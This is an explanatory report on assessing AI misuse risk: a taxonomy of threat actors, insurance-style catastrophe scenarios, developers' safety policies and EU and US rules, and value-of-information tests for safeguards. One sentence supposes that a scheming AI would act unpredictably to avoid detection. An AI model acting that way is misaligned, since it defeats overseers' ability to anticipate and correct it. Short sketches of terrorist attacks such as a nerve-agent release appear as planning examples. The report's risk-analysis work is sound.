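To use this method for AI misuse, analysts need a list of attacker types. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a standard way to describe them, mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It rates each attacker on six attributes, each with four or five levels.

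| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing AI services | Achieves breakthroughs with AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a few doing everything | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities |
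| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

Some of the levels come from records of past attacks. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million.

All six attributes in Zhang's taxonomy describe what an attacker can do rather than what he wants. This is deliberate, since Zhang defines the taxonomy in terms of capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI. Motives appear only in the text of two sample profiles, one of a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology and one of a group of five criminals who want money. The researcher would get the same ratings whether he wanted to kill thousands of people or frighten a city without killing anyone.

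The profiles help developers choose suitable tests. The researcher already has the relevant knowledge, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps people with doctorates plan a project, rather than whether it can teach novices biology. For the criminals, who know little about their targets, the tests should measure how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions.

Before releasing a model, a developer would publish a safety policy that includes profiles of the attackers it is worried about. The report accompanying each new model would then explain how the tests matched those profiles. An outside body could check both documents and record the results in a public registry, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. This would make it harder for a developer to test a model against a weak imaginary attacker and then claim that it is safe against everyone.

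It would also expose inconsistent ratings, which are easy to make. For example, Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience with AI beyond basic consumer services. That fits the lowest level of technical sophistication, but Zhang rates him at the second level, which is for people who run their own models.

The taxonomy is less useful for weighting. Its levels can combine in 12,500 ways, and Zhang doesn't estimate how many people fit any combination. An analyst would have to choose a few profiles, then estimate how many people fit each one, what their aims are and how often they attempt attacks.

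Mistakes about attackers matter more for open-weight models because the developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add restrictions if it sees a new kind of misuse. An open-weight developer has to choose safeguards for all future attackers at once, which is a good reason to give more weight to bad cases.

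### Stories for underwriters

Neither the worst-case rule nor weighting protects against an attack that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to extend the list of attacks considered. They are concerned about what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

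Their template is an exercise that the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sets for insurers. One scenario describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. Each insurer estimates what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

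For AI, an agency (which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of government) would write a similarly detailed story about a catastrophe. In one of the paper's sketches, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the loss if it happened. The agency would combine their answers with estimates for events that have already occurred, publish the result and write another story.

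The expected yearly loss is each scenario's yearly rate times its average loss, summed over all the scenarios. Suppose the agency writes ten scenarios, and the underwriters expect each to happen once in 1,000 years and cost $50 billion. The total is $500 million a year. An analyst who hadn't taken part and had thought of only three of the scenarios would get $150 million, $350 million too low by this measure.

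However, this compares the analyst's figure with the underwriters' figure, not with the true one. If the underwriters' rates were ten times too high, the true figure would be $50 million, and the analyst who missed seven scenarios would be closer to it than the underwriters. When Carpenter and colleagues model errors in the estimated losses, they assume that the errors average out to zero. They also warn that anxious writers and underwriters may exaggerate, and recommend keeping the two groups independent.

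The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of the method, because its questions to insurers cover losses but not the probability of the attack. Insurers know a lot about what buildings and injuries cost, but have no comparable experience of how often people attempt catastrophic attacks with AI.

The method doesn't explain attackers' choices either. In the subway story, the terrorist already wants to attack when the story begins, and in the mathematical model, catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this assumption of randomness may suit a scheming AI, which would avoid being predictable. Their argument doesn't apply to human attackers, who may imitate one another, as hijackers did after successful extortions.

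The stories may be more useful for finding safeguards than for estimating risk. Carpenter and colleagues want them to include points where a different decision would have prevented the catastrophe. In the subway story, for example, the AI could have refused to help or the laboratory could have refused access. A developer can then check which safeguards would have worked in many of the stories, even if nobody trusts the probabilities.

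### What current rules ask about attackers

Company rules mostly set thresholds on what a model can do, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* criticises them for not setting thresholds on risk itself. It contrasts them with US aviation rules, which limit how often a specific event may happen. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

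OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but sets no maximum acceptable probability for such harm. According to The Decoder, a capability counts as risk-relevant only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Judging plausibility could involve asking who would want to cause the harm, but a model can cross a threshold regardless of the answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) likewise describes the "Critical" cyber threshold by what a model can do. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

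OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that much of it dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. OpenAI seems not to have published a replacement by early November, when it rated another model "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a process for developing risk scenarios and threat models, which could cover attackers' aims.

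In April 2026 Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of 12 developers. Most concern skill or resources. Amazon's policy refers to someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. The policy of Magic, a smaller developer, refers to a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe attackers. A few policies use words such as "terrorists" or "malicious", but none of the descriptions Zhang quotes specifies what the attacker is trying to achieve.

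The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts more emphasis on risk modelling. It covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A company that uses the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to meet the code has to estimate how many attackers there are and how often they attempt an attack. These estimates require a view about intent, but the company can take them from experts without asking why anyone would attack.

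California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks, and New York's RAISE Act also requires disclosures. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about such risks rather than particular technical measures. Companies are therefore largely free to decide how much to consider attackers' aims.

A capability threshold resembles a worst-case rule, because it calls for safeguards once a model could enable severe harm, however few people want to cause it. This is sensible when nobody can rule out that such people exist and waiting to see how many try would be reckless. But like a worst-case rule, it can be criticized for giving remote possibilities too much weight, and safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the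 Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### When learning attackers' aims has no value

Before paying for research on what attackers want, a decision-maker can check whether the results could change her choice of safeguard. She lists the preferences attackers might plausibly have and works out the best safeguard for each. If the same safeguard is best in every case, learning the true preferences has no value for that decision. Brown and Cox make the general point that information that can't change a decision is worth nothing, even if it improves predictions.

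The table extends their example to show this. It gives expected deaths, in millions, for an attacker who wants only to succeed and for one who can see the defences and wants to cause as many deaths as possible.

| Defence | Can't research, wants success | Can't research, wants deaths | Can research B, wants success | Can research B, wants deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
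| Split | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

If the attacker can research plan B, splitting the defence is better whichever aim he has, so the defender gains nothing by learning it. If he can't do any research, his aim matters. A defender who thinks the two aims are equally likely would split the defence and expect 120,000 deaths. If she could learn his aim first, she would protect only B against the attacker who wants success, which would lower expected deaths by 30,000, to 90,000. A safeguard with the smallest worst case therefore doesn't automatically pass the test, because another may be better against some attackers.

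The test also works for attempt rates, which depend on how many people want to attack. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent half of the additional deaths in Righetti's AI scenario, which he values at about $100 billion a year. If attempt rates were ten times lower than he assumed, the safeguard would still prevent $5 billion of harm a year, so narrowing the estimate within that range wouldn't change the decision. But the lowest rate he considered was 1,500 times below his figure for science graduates. If everyone's attempt rate were that much lower, the benefit would be only about $33 million a year, and the safeguard wouldn't be worth its cost. A developer who finds such a low rate plausible has a reason to pay for better evidence about attackers. Otherwise, the developer can install the safeguard now.
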